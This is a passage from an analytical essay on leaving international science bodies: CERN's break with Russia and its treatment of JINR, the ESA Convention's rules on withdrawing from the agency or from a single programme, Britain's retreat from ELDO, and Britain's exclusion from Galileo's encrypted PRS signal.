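The brass stayed in CMS. Russia had no practical way to take back metal machined into part of a working detector, and CERN's general conditions would not have allowed its removal while the experiment was running.

CERN lost Russia's future contributions. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that CERN and its partners would have to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to maintain and run the experiments. They also had to replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had planned to supply for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. These sums are modest for CERN, and Spain alone now pays more than either each year.

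Skills were harder to replace than money. The heads of the four big experiments expected the decision to affect preparation of the LHC upgrade and the detection of collisions, according to Research Professional News' *Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads*. Russian teams spent much of 2024 handing over their tasks to colleagues from member states. Mnich thought the handover had succeeded in most cases, but said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer".

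### Why the Dubna institute kept its agreement

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, was founded in 1956 and exchanged staff and equipment with CERN throughout the Cold War. It had 16 member states in 2024, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026) gives the number as 15.

In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) and ruled out new collaborations with it. In June the Council announced that it planned to end its agreement with Russia, but said only that it would review the one with JINR, which ran until January 2025. In the same resolution, CERN acknowledged that JINR was an intergovernmental organisation, but also that it had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its funding. In 2024 the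 Council decided not to end the agreement with JINR.

Supporters of the exception argue that JINR belongs to all its member states, so cutting it off would also punish scientists from countries that had not invaded anyone. Hannes Jung, a German physicist on CMS and a founder of Science4Peace, values CERN's link with JINR as a channel of communication. Andrei Rostovtsev, another member of the group, went further, proposing in an interview with T-invariant that physicists from Russia take part in CERN's work through JINR.

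Opponents say JINR is international mainly in name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, cites public records showing that nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. She adds that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain goods for the military, and that Vladimir Putin held a meeting on defence and security there in June 2024. JINR's director is Trubnikov, who signed the 2019 agreement with CERN on behalf of the Russian government.

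Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative at CERN, makes the more serious claim that JINR worked directly with makers of military drones and missile systems between 2010 and 2024 and has joint ventures with the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian nuclear scientists may still spy on CERN through FSB-linked institute* (2025). JINR did not respond to Forbes, which first published the accusations. Grynyov represents a country at war with Russia, so his accusations need independent confirmation. The case against the exception does not depend on them, because CERN itself accepts that Russia provides most of JINR's funding. The Council gave more weight to JINR's legal status than to who funds it.

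The exception for JINR is also limited. In the summer of 2026, CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR* still stated that the institute's participation continued but that CERN could not issue new contracts to its people. Rostovtsev had hoped that physicists who lost their place in 2024 could return through JINR, but this rule makes that difficult. JINR's group at CERN will also shrink as members retire or move on, since no young scientists can join it. Under its terms, the agreement should now run until January 2030, and the next deadline for notice is in mid-2029.

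Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in 2025, but its Western partners had not done so by June 2026. Grynyov complained about this in a Kyiv newspaper, according to *Укро-академик негодует* (2026), a hostile summary on the pro-Russian site PolitNavigator.

### Open results, closed collaborations

CERN still has to publish its results, so physicists in Russia can read new LHC papers as soon as anyone else. But those at Russian institutes can no longer work with the unpublished data behind the papers or help to decide what the experiments measure next. Spanish physicists in the 1970s could rely on film that colleagues shared with them, but colleagues can do less for Russian physicists because the Council also ended the agreements under which their institutes belonged to each experiment. John Ellis, a theorist at King's College London who was analysing ATLAS data with Russian colleagues, expected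 those colleagues to lose access to the data.

CERN eased the effects of the break by treating these scientists like anyone else who leaves a collaboration. They would be listed as authors on the collaboration's papers for another year. After that, someone who had spent a decade building a detector would get no credit for the data it later recorded. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave could use CERN data for a year to finish their theses, and Mnich said CERN might extend this.

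The dispute over credit also delayed publication. After the invasion, some members of the LHC experiments did not want to publish papers that named Russian institutes. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) reports that the experiments put their publications on hold. Researchers estimated that dozens of ATLAS papers were waiting, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*.

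In February 2023 the four big experiments agreed on a compromise, whose text appears in slides by Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023). Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes and from JINR would still be named on papers, with a personal identification number. The papers would replace the name of each author's institute with a statement that it was "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Journals would receive the full list of institutes privately. The statement was no longer true of Russian institutes after their agreement ended in November 2024.

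In an open letter reported by UA.News in October 2026 (*Ukraine has called on the international scientific community to cease cooperation*), two Ukrainian ministries asked publishers to reject, without peer review, manuscripts from authors representing Russian research institutions. Like the CERN Council, the ministries said they objected to the institutions and not to the nationality of individual researchers. Their proposal goes further than CERN's decision, which stopped Russian institutes from taking part in its experiments, because it would also stop them from publishing work they had done on their own.

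## What the ESA Convention says about leaving

The ESA Convention covers a member's departure in much more detail than CERN's does. A departing state must keep paying its share of contracts the agency has already signed. It also keeps the rights it has acquired, a subject CERN's convention does not cover. Members can leave a single programme and stay in the agency. European governments signed the convention in 1975, after a decade in which Britain had threatened to leave a joint rocket programme and then refused to pay for its continuation.

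### Britain's retreat from ELDO

ESA replaced two older organisations. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) built scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was developing a rocket called Europa to launch satellites. ELDO's members were Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia. Australia provided a test range at Woomera instead of money. Britain, France and West Germany built the rocket's three stages, according to SpaceNews. The British stage, Blue Streak, was at the bottom.

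Britain was paying 38.79% of the costs, which had reached about £80 million by March 1966. That June, the London *Times* reported that Britain might leave because it could no longer carry so large a share, according to the N.Z. Press Association. Ministers met in Paris in July and agreed on new shares for all remaining work, starting on 1 January 1967. These were 27% each for Britain and West Germany, 25% for France, 12% for Italy, and 9% for Belgium and the Netherlands together, according to Hansard (1966), the official record of the British Parliament. The ministers also capped the members' total commitments at about £118 million.

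The other members' combined share of the bill therefore rose from about 61% to 73%, and Britain stayed in ELDO. Frederick Mulley, the aviation minister, told MPs that the government "never had any intention of leaving", but some of them plainly did not believe him. *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000) has a section titled "Britain's threat to withdraw from ELDO and the concessions made to her".

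In April 1968 Britain refused any new commitments to ELDO beyond the programme due to end in 1971. The government argued that the rockets would cost too much to develop and produce, and that their uses were limited and speculative. Britain still had to pay for the existing programme. Lord Shackleton, leader of the House of Lords, thought some of this money would be wasted but said Britain could not drop out of what it had agreed to (Hansard, 1968). In a written answer in May, the minister of technology, Tony Benn, put the remaining payments at £27.6 million: £10.7 million for 1968, £10.1 million for 1969, £4.6 million for 1970 and £2.2 million for 1971 (Hansard, 1968). He estimated that Britain would save about £10 million a year after that.

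Benn insisted that this was not a withdrawal, and legally he had a point. Under ELDO's convention (UK Treaty Series, 1964), every member had to help pay for programmes after the initial one unless it formally declared that it was not interested. Britain could therefore decline the next programme and remain a member.

The others were left with a rocket whose first stage was British. In February 1969 France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium supported completing a European rocket without Britain and Italy, according to The Spectator (1969). Benn had been willing to let the partners take over Blue Streak at cost, but it was unclear whether he would offer the same to a group of four. Europa's second version flew only once, in November 1971, and exploded about 150 seconds after ignition, and ELDO never recovered. Australia gave notice on 30 September 1974 and ceased to be a party to the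 convention on 1 January 1975, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation for the Development*.

By then European governments had agreed on a different arrangement. According to ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency*, two package deals in 1971 and 1973 combined a compulsory science programme with optional programmes for practical uses of space, a new launcher called Ariane and a laboratory for the American space shuttle. A government that did not want to fund rockets could therefore pay for science without paying for Ariane.

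The exit rules changed too. ESRO's 1962 convention, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Research Organisation* (1964), set a notice period and required a departing member to compensate the organisation for lost property. It did not cover unpaid contracts or acquired rights, but the ESA Convention does. ELDO's troubles probably explain at least the rules on money, though this is an inference from the order of events.

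### Leaving the agency

ESA's consolidated text of the convention, in force from 1 January 2010 (ESA, 2010), has the same exit rules as its *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005). By then the Council, in which all member states sit, had amended only the convention's annexes, in 1995, 2001, 2005 and 2009. The rules on leaving the agency are in Article XXIV, which can change only if every member government accepts the amendment. The rules on leaving a programme are in Annex III, which the Council can change by a unanimous vote. A government planning to leave a programme should therefore check for Council decisions since 2010.

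Members have been able to withdraw from the convention since October 1986, six years after it came into force. A state withdraws by notifying the French government, which keeps the treaty. As at CERN, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, so a state that gave notice in 2027 would leave on 31 December 2028.

After leaving, a member still owes its share of the payments on contracts signed under the budget for the year in which it gave notice, and under earlier budgets. Some of these payments can fall due after it leaves because ESA's Council approves *contract authority*, which is permission to sign contracts whose bills fall due later. If ESA ordered a satellite under its 2027 budget and paid the builder in instalments until 2032, a member that gave notice in 2027 would owe its share of every instalment, including those due in the four years after it left.

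The rule does not cover contracts that ESA first signs in 2028, when the state is still a member. The state pays its normal contribution to the 2028 budget but owes nothing on those contracts after it leaves. The other members therefore have a year in which they can sign contracts knowing that they will have to pay the later bills themselves. A state that gave notice on 1 January 2028 instead of the day before would remain a member for another year and would also owe its share of all the contracts signed in 2028.

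A state that leaves must also indemnify ESA for any loss of property on its territory. This matters most to the countries that host the agency's sites. ESA has its headquarters in Paris and an establishment, ESTEC, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, so France or the Netherlands could face a large claim if it left. The host can avoid paying if it agrees with ESA that the agency may keep using the site. The agreement must settle which parts of the convention still apply there. For example, ESA would want a former member to keep observing the annex that protects the agency's property from confiscation.

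The departing state and ESA must then "jointly determine any additional obligations", but the convention gives no formula or deadline for doing so. The obvious candidate is staff pensions, a cost that CERN's convention also leaves unsettled. Because the decision is joint, neither side can set the amount alone. The Council decides for ESA by a simple majority of the states voting, since the convention sets no special majority for this decision. The departing state keeps its vote during the notice period, and no rule stops it from voting on its own exit terms.

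The departing state keeps the rights it has acquired up to the date its exit takes effect, including any acquired during the notice period.

Returning would be cheaper for some states than for others. The ESA Convention requires the special entry payment only from states that were not parties to the ESRO or ELDO conventions. Read literally, this rule would let Britain or Spain leave and rejoin without the payment, while Poland would have to pay it again. All existing members would still have to agree to readmit any of these states.

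No state seems to have used Article XXIV so far. ESA's list of ratifications has 22 states up to November 2015, and Slovenia ratified later (Tax-Fin-Lex, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije*, 2025). That makes 23, which is the number of members today. Britain stayed in ESA when it left the EU. The rules on denunciation are therefore untested, and several of the questions below have no precedent to settle them.

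### Expulsion on the same terms

Under Article XVIII, two-thirds of the members can vote to expel a state, which then leaves on the same terms as a state that resigns under Article XXIV. It owes its share of existing contracts and compensation for lost property, and it keeps its acquired rights.

ESRO's convention had applied only the property rule to an expelled state. The ESA rule is more generous in one respect, since a government that has stopped paying or broken the treaty can keep using inventions that the others helped to fund. One argument for this leniency is that if expulsion cancelled these rights, a two-thirds majority would gain by expelling a member, and smaller states would have reason to worry about how the others interpreted "obligations". ESA can still pursue an expelled state for the money it owes.

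The cross-reference to Article XXIV leaves the date of expulsion slightly unclear. A state that resigns must wait until the end of the following year to leave. Under Article XVIII, a state in default ceases to be a member "on a decision of the Council", which most naturally means immediately. On that reading, an expelled state would have no notice period to collect documents or place orders, and its acquired rights would be those it held on the day of the vote.

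### Leaving one programme

The Council accepts an optional programme by a majority of all the members. Any member has three months to declare that it is not interested, much as under ELDO's convention. The remaining states draw up a *declaration*, which sets out the programme's phases, timetable, expected cost (the "indicative financial envelope") and shares, along with the length and amount of their first binding commitment. A state that cannot accept the declaration by its deadline drops out before taking on any of these commitments.

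After that, a state can leave only in certain circumstances. One is when the programme is about to enter a new phase, such as construction after design. The new phase can start only if two-thirds of the participating states vote for it and those states provide at least two-thirds of the money. If the vote fails, the states that want to continue work out how to do so, and the rest can stop. Annex III gives no such right to a state that votes against the new phase and loses. That state would have to rely on its declaration, which may have committed it only to the earlier phase.

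A state can also leave a programme when costs rise by more than 20%. If the programme begins with a project definition phase, the participants reassess the cost when that phase ends, and any participant may withdraw if the new estimate exceeds the original financial envelope by more than 20%. Later in a programme, a participant may withdraw if the cumulative overrun exceeds 20% of the original envelope or of the one revised after project definition. Increases due to inflation do not count and are handled under a separate procedure.

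These rules would have given Britain less room to bargain in 1966. A member unhappy with its share could still threaten to leave ESA, but it could not leave a single programme over a 10% overrun. Once costs had passed the 20% limit, it could leave the programme without having to persuade anyone that costs were out of control.

A state's withdrawal from a programme takes effect when the Council receives a report from the remaining states on how they will continue. The departing state therefore does not fully control its exit date. Annex III sets no deadline for the report, but the remaining states have reasons not to delay, since they need to know who is paying.

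ESA owns the satellites, other products and equipment on behalf of the participating states, and only the Council can transfer them. A state that has paid for 15% of a satellite cannot take possession of its share, sell it or demand a refund. A state that leaves keeps the rights the participants had acquired by the date of its exit, but gains no further rights or obligations from the part of the programme it has left.

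Under Annex III, a state that leaves owes its share of payments under contract authority approved for the current and earlier years, if the payments relate to the phase in progress. Article XXIV is worded slightly differently and counts only contract authority that ESA has used. Under Annex III, ESA could perhaps sign a contract after a state had left, using contract authority the Council had approved earlier, and charge that state its share.

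The participants can also unanimously agree on a stricter rule in the declaration. A state that leaves must then pay its full share of the original envelope, or of the sub-envelopes for particular phases. This protects the others if a partner leaves halfway through. It also makes a government think harder before joining, because withdrawing no longer saves it any of the money it promised.

### A programme that runs over budget

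Suppose several members start a satellite programme with an envelope of €1,000 million, and one of them has a 15% share, so it expects to pay €150 million. If the estimate rises to €1,150 million, its contribution would rise to €172.5 million. The overrun is 15%, so the state cannot withdraw from the programme, although it could still give notice to leave ESA itself. If the estimate reaches €1,250 million, the overrun is 25% and the state may withdraw.

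By then ESA has signed contracts worth €700 million for the current phase, all under budgets for the current and earlier years, and has paid €500 million of this. The state has contributed €75 million, or 15% of those payments. It still owes €30 million under the ordinary rule, which is 15% of the €200 million left to pay on those contracts, or €75 million under the stricter rule, which is the rest of the €150 million it promised at the start.

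If the state instead left ESA altogether, giving notice on the same day, it would pay the same €30 million on the existing contracts and also contribute to the programme for another year. If ESA signed new contracts during that year and €60 million fell due on them before the state left, the state's share would be €9 million.

| Way of leaving | Earliest opportunity | Still to pay | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
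| Programme, ordinary rule | Overrun above 20% | €30 million | €105 million |
| Programme, full-share rule | Overrun above 20% | €75 million | €150 million |
| ESA as a whole | Any time, after notice | €39 million | €114 million |

The last row covers only this programme. A state that denounced the convention to leave it would also leave all its other ESA programmes and owe money on their contracts.

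If the state had stayed to the end, it would have paid €187.5 million. Under the ordinary rule, its departure leaves the other participants to cover an extra €82.5 million. Under the stricter full-share rule, the state must still pay its original commitment but not later increases, so the others cover only its €37.5 million share of the cost overrun.

The state's departure can also cause others to leave. With 15% of the funding gone, each remaining participant has to pay about 18% more towards the work that ESA has not yet contracted. A 20% share would rise to about 23.5%, and a 22% share to almost 26%, which is more than the 25% that the normal scale of contributions can require of a state. Since the overrun has passed 20%, every other participant may also withdraw.

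The result also depends on when and why costs rose. If the increase to €1,150 million came from the reassessment after project definition, that figure can become the new baseline. An increase to €1,250 million is then an overrun of less than 9%, and no state may leave until the estimate passes €1,380 million. Inflation can also prevent a state from leaving. If €60 million of the original €250 million increase were due to higher prices, the remaining €190 million would be below the 20% threshold. A government that wanted to leave would therefore first argue about price indices and baselines.

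### Which rights a leaver keeps

The convention protects acquired rights without defining them. A departing state might claim a continuing licence to use ESA's technology or a right to buy products in future. On the narrowest reading, the state keeps only the documents and equipment it already has. Which rights a state keeps depends on what Articles III and IX grant to members.

Article III extends free use of ESA's inventions and data to companies and institutes in each member state. ESRO's convention instead provided that technical results should normally be published, subject to patents, so a former member could usually read them like anyone else. Because ESA's members have rights that outsiders lack, a clause on acquired rights protects more at ESA than it would have at ESRO.

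The better reading of the convention is that a state that leaves ESA keeps its licence to the inventions and data ESA owned when it left. The argument against this is that Article III gives the right to "Member States", which a leaver no longer is. But the convention grants nearly all its rights to member states. If they all ended with membership, the clause on acquired rights would protect almost nothing, and lawyers generally avoid reading a treaty in a way that makes one of its clauses pointless. The leaver also needs the licence to go on using technical drawings it already holds.

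That licence would not cover improvements that ESA made later. It is less clear whether a departing state would have a right to see something that ESA already owned but had not yet shown to its members. The convention requires ESA to disclose what it owns, so the state could argue that it acquired this right before its membership ended. The state would be safer requesting everything during the notice period. Afterwards its territory is outside the agency, and sending technology there may require authorisation under rules that the Council adopts by a two-thirds majority.

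Two-thirds of the members can also adopt the detailed rules for applying Article III, which affect the scope of a licence. They could tighten these rules during a departing state's notice period. Because the state keeps only what it has acquired by the date it leaves, it could leave with a narrower licence than it had when it gave notice. It could object that the Council had used its power unfairly, but nothing in Article XXIV requires the rules to stay as they were on the day of notice.

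It is harder to say whether a state can use an invention that a contractor makes after the state has left, under a contract the state is still paying for. In the example above, the departing state owes €30 million towards such contracts, or €75 million under the stricter rule, and could reasonably claim a right to the results. Annex III weakens that claim, because the state keeps the rights it acquired up to its exit and gains none afterwards from "the remaining part of the programme". The state's best argument is that a contract signed before it left belongs to the part it took part in. The text allows that reading, but the other is more natural, so a state may well have to pay for work it can't use. Founders who wanted a different result would have to link the licence to payment.

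A state that leaves a programme but stays in ESA is in a much stronger position. Article III lets all member states use ESA's own inventions, whether or not they funded the programme, so the state can use even those that ESA acquires after it leaves. But it is no longer one of the participating states, with which ESA must share inventions and technical data from the programme's contracts, including those that ESA does not own.

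Article IX requires ESA to arrange the supply of products developed in a programme to any member state that "has taken part in the funding" and asks for them for its own purposes. The state pays the cost, and it can ask ESA whether the manufacturer's price is fair. ELDO had a similar arrangement that let members buy Europa rockets without paying again for their development. In 1968 Benn estimated that each rocket would cost £7 million, assuming a production run of five.

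A state that has left the programme but not the agency seems to meet both conditions, because it is still a member and helped to fund the programme. The other participants could argue that the clean break in Annex III ends its claims, but its right to ask for the product comes from payments it made before it left. It probably has a good claim at least to products that existed when it left, but its claim to versions the others later developed with their own money is less clear.

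A state that has left ESA altogether no longer meets the first condition. If it ordered a product before leaving and ESA agreed to arrange the supply, it has a strong claim to delivery, because others only have to carry out the agreement. Without an order, it can only hope to buy something later. The convention limits the offer to members, even though supplying a former member would cost ESA nothing because the buyer covers every expense. A departing government that expects to need spare parts in ten years should order them before it leaves or write the supply into its exit terms.

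A country that leaves also loses its companies' claim to a fair share of ESA's work. To measure this share, ESA divides the country's share of contracts by its share of contributions, and aims for a result of 1. A country that paid 15% of the total and received 13.5% of the contracts, weighted for technological interest, would score 0.9. The Council formally reviews these figures every five years and can't set the minimum below 0.8. A country that leaves before the next review probably can't claim any missing work, because the convention provides for shortfalls to be corrected through future contracts and doesn't treat them as debts. Contracts that its companies have already signed are separate agreements with ESA and don't end just because the country leaves.

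### Who settles a dispute

If the Council cannot settle a dispute about the convention, either side can take it to arbitration. Each party chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. Their majority decision is binding and cannot be appealed. The convention's article on disputes allows ESA itself to be a party, unlike CERN. ESRO's convention sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases.

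Arbitrators could decide whether a licence was an acquired right or whether an overrun had passed 20%. They would have more trouble with the "additional obligations" that ESA and the departing state must agree on, because Article XXIV gives no standard for setting the amount. They could still find that one side had refused to negotiate.

The arbitration clause covers disputes between member states, or between a member state and ESA. A state that has already left could argue that the dispute arose while it was a member, or that access to arbitration is one of the rights it keeps. Both arguments are reasonable, but ESA could contest them, and the state would then have to settle whether it could use arbitration before its claims about its licence or money were heard. A state that resigns can avoid this by starting arbitration during its notice period. An expelled state may lose its membership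 on the day of the vote, so it would have to start before the Council met.

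## Britain's exclusion from Galileo's secure signal

Britain belonged to the EU when Galileo was designed, and British engineers helped develop the software for the Public Regulated Service (PRS), the satellites' encrypted signal. EU law gives member states a right to use the PRS and requires other countries to negotiate for access, so Britain's right ended automatically with its membership. As well as access, Britain wanted to keep building the most sensitive equipment and checking the design, which the EU allows only its members to do. In November 2018 it stopped asking for access, and it got none of its money back.

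### How the encrypted signal works

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a *ranging code*, a long sequence of ones and zeros timed by an atomic clock. The receiver generates its own copy and shifts it in time until the two match. The shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance. Galileo's satellites orbit about 23,200 kilometres up, so a signal needs at least 77 thousandths of a second to reach the ground, and a timing error of one millionth of a second makes the distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver needs four satellites because it has to find four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock.

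The codes for Galileo's open signal are public, so any phone can use them. An attacker can also broadcast them with false timing, which makes receivers miscalculate their position. For the PRS, the satellites generate the code with a cipher and a secret key, so it looks random to anyone without the key. The signal is also weaker than the background radio noise when it reaches the ground, so an outsider cannot easily read the code off the air. A receiver with the key generates the same code and matches it against the signal. Encryption makes spoofing much harder because an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code in advance, but the attacker may still be able to record the real signal and rebroadcast it slightly late.

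In September 2026 ESA tested the same principle in a different Galileo service, for civilians. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* describes how five satellites broadcast encrypted ranging signals for two hours, which receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used to calculate their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at an annual event where the authorities deliberately jam and spoof signals. The civilian service will be free to use worldwide, so its encryption serves only to protect users from false signals, while the PRS also uses encryption to restrict access.

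Encryption does little against jamming, so the PRS relies partly on its choice of frequencies. The Centre for European Reform (2018) explained that the PRS would use a range of frequencies so it could keep working even if an adversary jammed all of Galileo's other transmissions. A powerful jammer on the PRS frequencies could still block the signal nearby.

### Who hands out the keys

The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* sets the rules for access to the PRS. Every member state that uses the service must set up a competent PRS authority, a national body that obtains keys from the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre and distributes them to users in its country. The authority also sorts users into groups and manages access rights for each group or user. Each government decides who its users are and what they may do with the signal, within common minimum standards. RUSI's *Brexit in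 Space* gives the police and emergency services as examples of users, and armed forces are an obvious addition.

Galileo's managers can cut off a single user, a group or a whole country. To cut off a country, the monitoring centre stops sending keys to its national authority. Receivers in that country's ships and vehicles keep working until their last keys expire, after which they cannot generate the right code.

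A country also needs approved equipment. Under the PRS Decision, a company may develop or make PRS receivers, or the *security modules* that protect their keys and do their cryptographic work, only if it is established in a member state and authorised by Galileo's Security Accreditation Board. The national authority supervises the company, and each authorisation is reviewed at least every five years. The board can revoke it at any time if the company breaks the security rules. Firms may export PRS equipment, software or technology from the EU only under an agreement with the receiving country. A country outside the system therefore cannot lawfully buy new receivers from EU companies, and it also has no keys for the receivers it already has.

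### What a third country can negotiate

Member states, the Council of the EU, the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service have a right to "unlimited and uninterrupted access" to the PRS anywhere in the world. A non-EU country can take part only after concluding two agreements with the EU. One is a security of information agreement, which requires it to protect classified information at least as well as member states do. The other sets the terms on which it may use the PRS.

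The access agreement can allow the country's firms to make receivers under specific conditions, but Article 3(5) excludes security modules. A foreign user could therefore build most of a receiver but would have to get the security module, its most sensitive part, from an EU supplier. The Council must approve any agreement. Under the Decision's preamble, negotiators should take account of democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and the Commission should study whether to charge for the PRS, including what third countries would pay.

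These rules neither oblige the EU to conclude an agreement nor set a deadline for one, and they give former members no special treatment. According to the preamble, hosting a Galileo reference station does not by itself make a third country a PRS participant. This matters to Norway, and it mattered to Britain, which had Galileo stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island.

The rules on third countries have outlasted the dispute. The Decision is still in force, and the EU's 2021 space regulation did not change the requirement for two agreements. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) contains a correction to the Decision, but it concerns an obvious error in the Czech version.

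### The Commission acts before Britain leaves

Britain expected to leave the EU in March 2019, then remain under most EU law during a transition period until the end of 2020. The Commission began excluding it from work on Galileo's future more than a year before the planned departure. On 24 January 2018 the Commission's secretary-general, Alexander Italianer, wrote to Britain's ambassador to the EU about discussions of Galileo's development after 2019. According to the UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018, which quotes the letter, the Commission suggested that British involvement in those discussions "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system.

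The Commission was more concerned about British officials learning the design than about Britain holding keys. It could stop issuing keys on the day Britain left, but the officials would still know any design they had already seen. If Britain was going to be outside the EU by the time the new equipment entered service, the Commission had to withhold the design while Britain was still a member.

The EU also moved the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre's back-up site out of Swanwick, near Southampton. Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May*, an analysis from early 2018, reported that the site was moving to Spain because of the sensitivity of the PRS. The monitoring centre supplies the keys, so keeping the site in Britain would have left part of the EU's control over access in a third country. In May Britain offered to keep Swanwick as a back-up to the sites in France and Spain, without success.

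British companies were losing work at the same time. The contracts for Galileo and EGNOS limited work to EU nationals and companies based in the EU. Bidders had to explain how they would still meet these conditions after March 2019, and they faced penalties if they did not. A British company therefore had to plan to move work to the continent or hand the contract to another firm, and few consortia would want a partner in that position. Britain complained in particular about the tenders for Galileo's ground mission segment and its next batch of satellites, Batch 4. It asked the EU to reopen them and to declare that British firms could bid for all work, including secure work.

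The EU's draft terms for the transition period could have prolonged the exclusion. Britain would lose its role in running EU bodies and its place in expert groups, according to Iptegrity. A March 2018 draft also allowed the EU to treat Britain as a non-member where a programme would otherwise give it "security-related sensitive information". Britain asked the EU to promise not to use this exception for Galileo. Article 127(7)(b) of the final Withdrawal Agreement kept the exception for programmes that would continue after the transition.

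The House of Commons' European Scrutiny Committee concluded in April 2018 that the EU could exclude Britain from the PRS (European Sources Online, *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service*, 2018). Two days after the report came out, Lord Henley, a business minister, told the House of Lords that Britain wanted to stay in Galileo if it and its companies could take part "on a fair and open basis" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th April 2018*, 2018).

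### What Britain asked for

Britain set out its full case on 24 May 2018 in the six-page *Technical Note*. It accepted that it would need a security of information agreement, a PRS access agreement and a wider cooperation agreement on satellite navigation, rather than claiming to keep a member's rights automatically. It also gave up any claim to attend meetings unrelated to security, or to help decide which other third countries could use the PRS, except on security grounds.

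The table compares Britain's main requests with what the PRS Decision offers members and third countries.

| Benefit | EU member | Third country with both agreements | Britain's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the signal | Unlimited, uninterrupted access by right | On the agreed terms | Guaranteed, unrestricted access |
| Making receivers | Yes, with authorisation | Possible under the agreement | Yes |
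| Making security modules | Yes, with authorisation | No | Yes |
| Security information | As a member, under common rules | Whatever the agreement provides | Everything needed to check the system |
| Security meetings | Takes part | No right to attend | Attendance, including at the Security Accreditation Board |

Only the first two requests were clearly within what the EU could offer a third country. The request to make security modules contradicted the text of the Decision. The requests for information and meetings did not contradict it as plainly, but granting them would have put a non-member inside the bodies that judge whether the system is secure.

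Britain regarded the whole package as essential, a position that de Selding's *UK to EU* summed up as all or nothing. It rejected "user access" to the PRS because this would not let Britain check the system's integrity for itself. Guto Bebb, the defence procurement minister, told a UK parliamentary committee that the requirements in the note were red lines. Without them, Britain would not help pay for Galileo at all.

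### Britain's arguments

Britain's first argument was that it had helped to build Galileo. Its companies had worked on the satellites' payloads, the ground control segment and the PRS software. Britain said its space industry turned over £14 billion a year, about 7% of the world total. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) put the industry's 2016/17 income at £14.8 billion, but its share of the global space economy at only 5.1%. Nobody seriously disputed the industry's part in Galileo, but that work had created no right to future contracts.

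The defence argument was stronger. British and European forces would train and fight together, so using the same encrypted service would help them. Britain was already developing military receivers that would use the PRS, and joint weapons programmes increasingly depended on being able to export such equipment. These are good reasons for an access agreement but weaker ones for letting Britain build security modules, since forces can share a signal even if their countries don't all build the modules.

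Britain had a separate and reasonable motive for wanting to check the design, because a government that guides weapons by a signal wants to know that nobody has tampered with the equipment and that nobody will switch the signal off. Britain claimed that any gap in its involvement would create an "irreparable security risk", because it would have neither made nor checked some of the components. The risk may not have been irreparable, since the EU could have let British experts inspect the components later. But Britain could not rely on that while the EU was refusing to let it see the designs.

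It also warned that removing British firms from secure work could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the programme up to €1 billion more. The note gives no calculation for these figures, which are upper limits from a government that wanted to stay in the programme. The PRS was very late, but that does not prove Britain right, because *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav* (AFP, June 2018) already reported that Galileo would not be fully operational until 2026.

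Britain's best legal argument came from the Joint Report of December 2017, which recorded the two sides' early agreement on the terms of departure. Under paragraph 71, Britain would keep taking part in EU programmes funded from the 2014–2020 budget, and its eligibility to apply would be "unaffected by the UK's withdrawal". Britain pointed out that the paragraph set no restrictions. The EU could reply that eligible applicants still had to meet security conditions. Even so, Britain had fair grounds to complain, because it was being asked to keep paying into a budget while its firms could not compete for some of the contracts.

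Finally, Britain bargained with what it could offer or withhold. It was willing to pay an appropriate share of the costs, follow the same security rules as members, report any faults or threats it found, and keep hosting the two stations in the South Atlantic. LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) treated the mention of these stations as a gentle reminder of what the EU stood to lose. But they gave Britain only modest leverage, because the EU could look for other sites.

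### The EU's arguments

Bay Radio's *UK wants £1bn back from EU if it is excluded from Galileo* reported the Commission's argument that Britain, like any other third country, would have to apply to use Galileo's secure service, the PRS, after it left the EU. Iptegrity's *Galileo* concluded that the EU had refused Britain's main demand, full access to the PRS. That analysis draws on slides about EU space activities, which the EU published in June 2018 as part of the negotiations, and on the Commission's proposal for a new space regulation.

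Equal treatment is a good argument for excluding Britain from making security modules, because the Decision bars every third country from making them. If the EU had made an exception for Britain, the United States and Norway could have asked for the same. The argument is less complete for the signal itself, because the rules allow the EU to grant access on generous terms or refuse it, without specifying what terms it should have offered a close military ally. It is even less complete for January 2018, when Britain was still a member state with full rights. For that period, the EU had to rely on the danger of revealing designs to a country that would soon be outside the EU.

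The EU's argument about autonomy concerns dependence on non-members. The EU built Galileo partly to avoid depending on other countries for navigation, and the preamble to the PRS Decision describes the programme as strategically important for the Union's independence. If a British factory made the security modules, the EU would need a non-member's cooperation to repair or replace the most sensitive part of its own system, even if Britain remained a reliable ally for decades.

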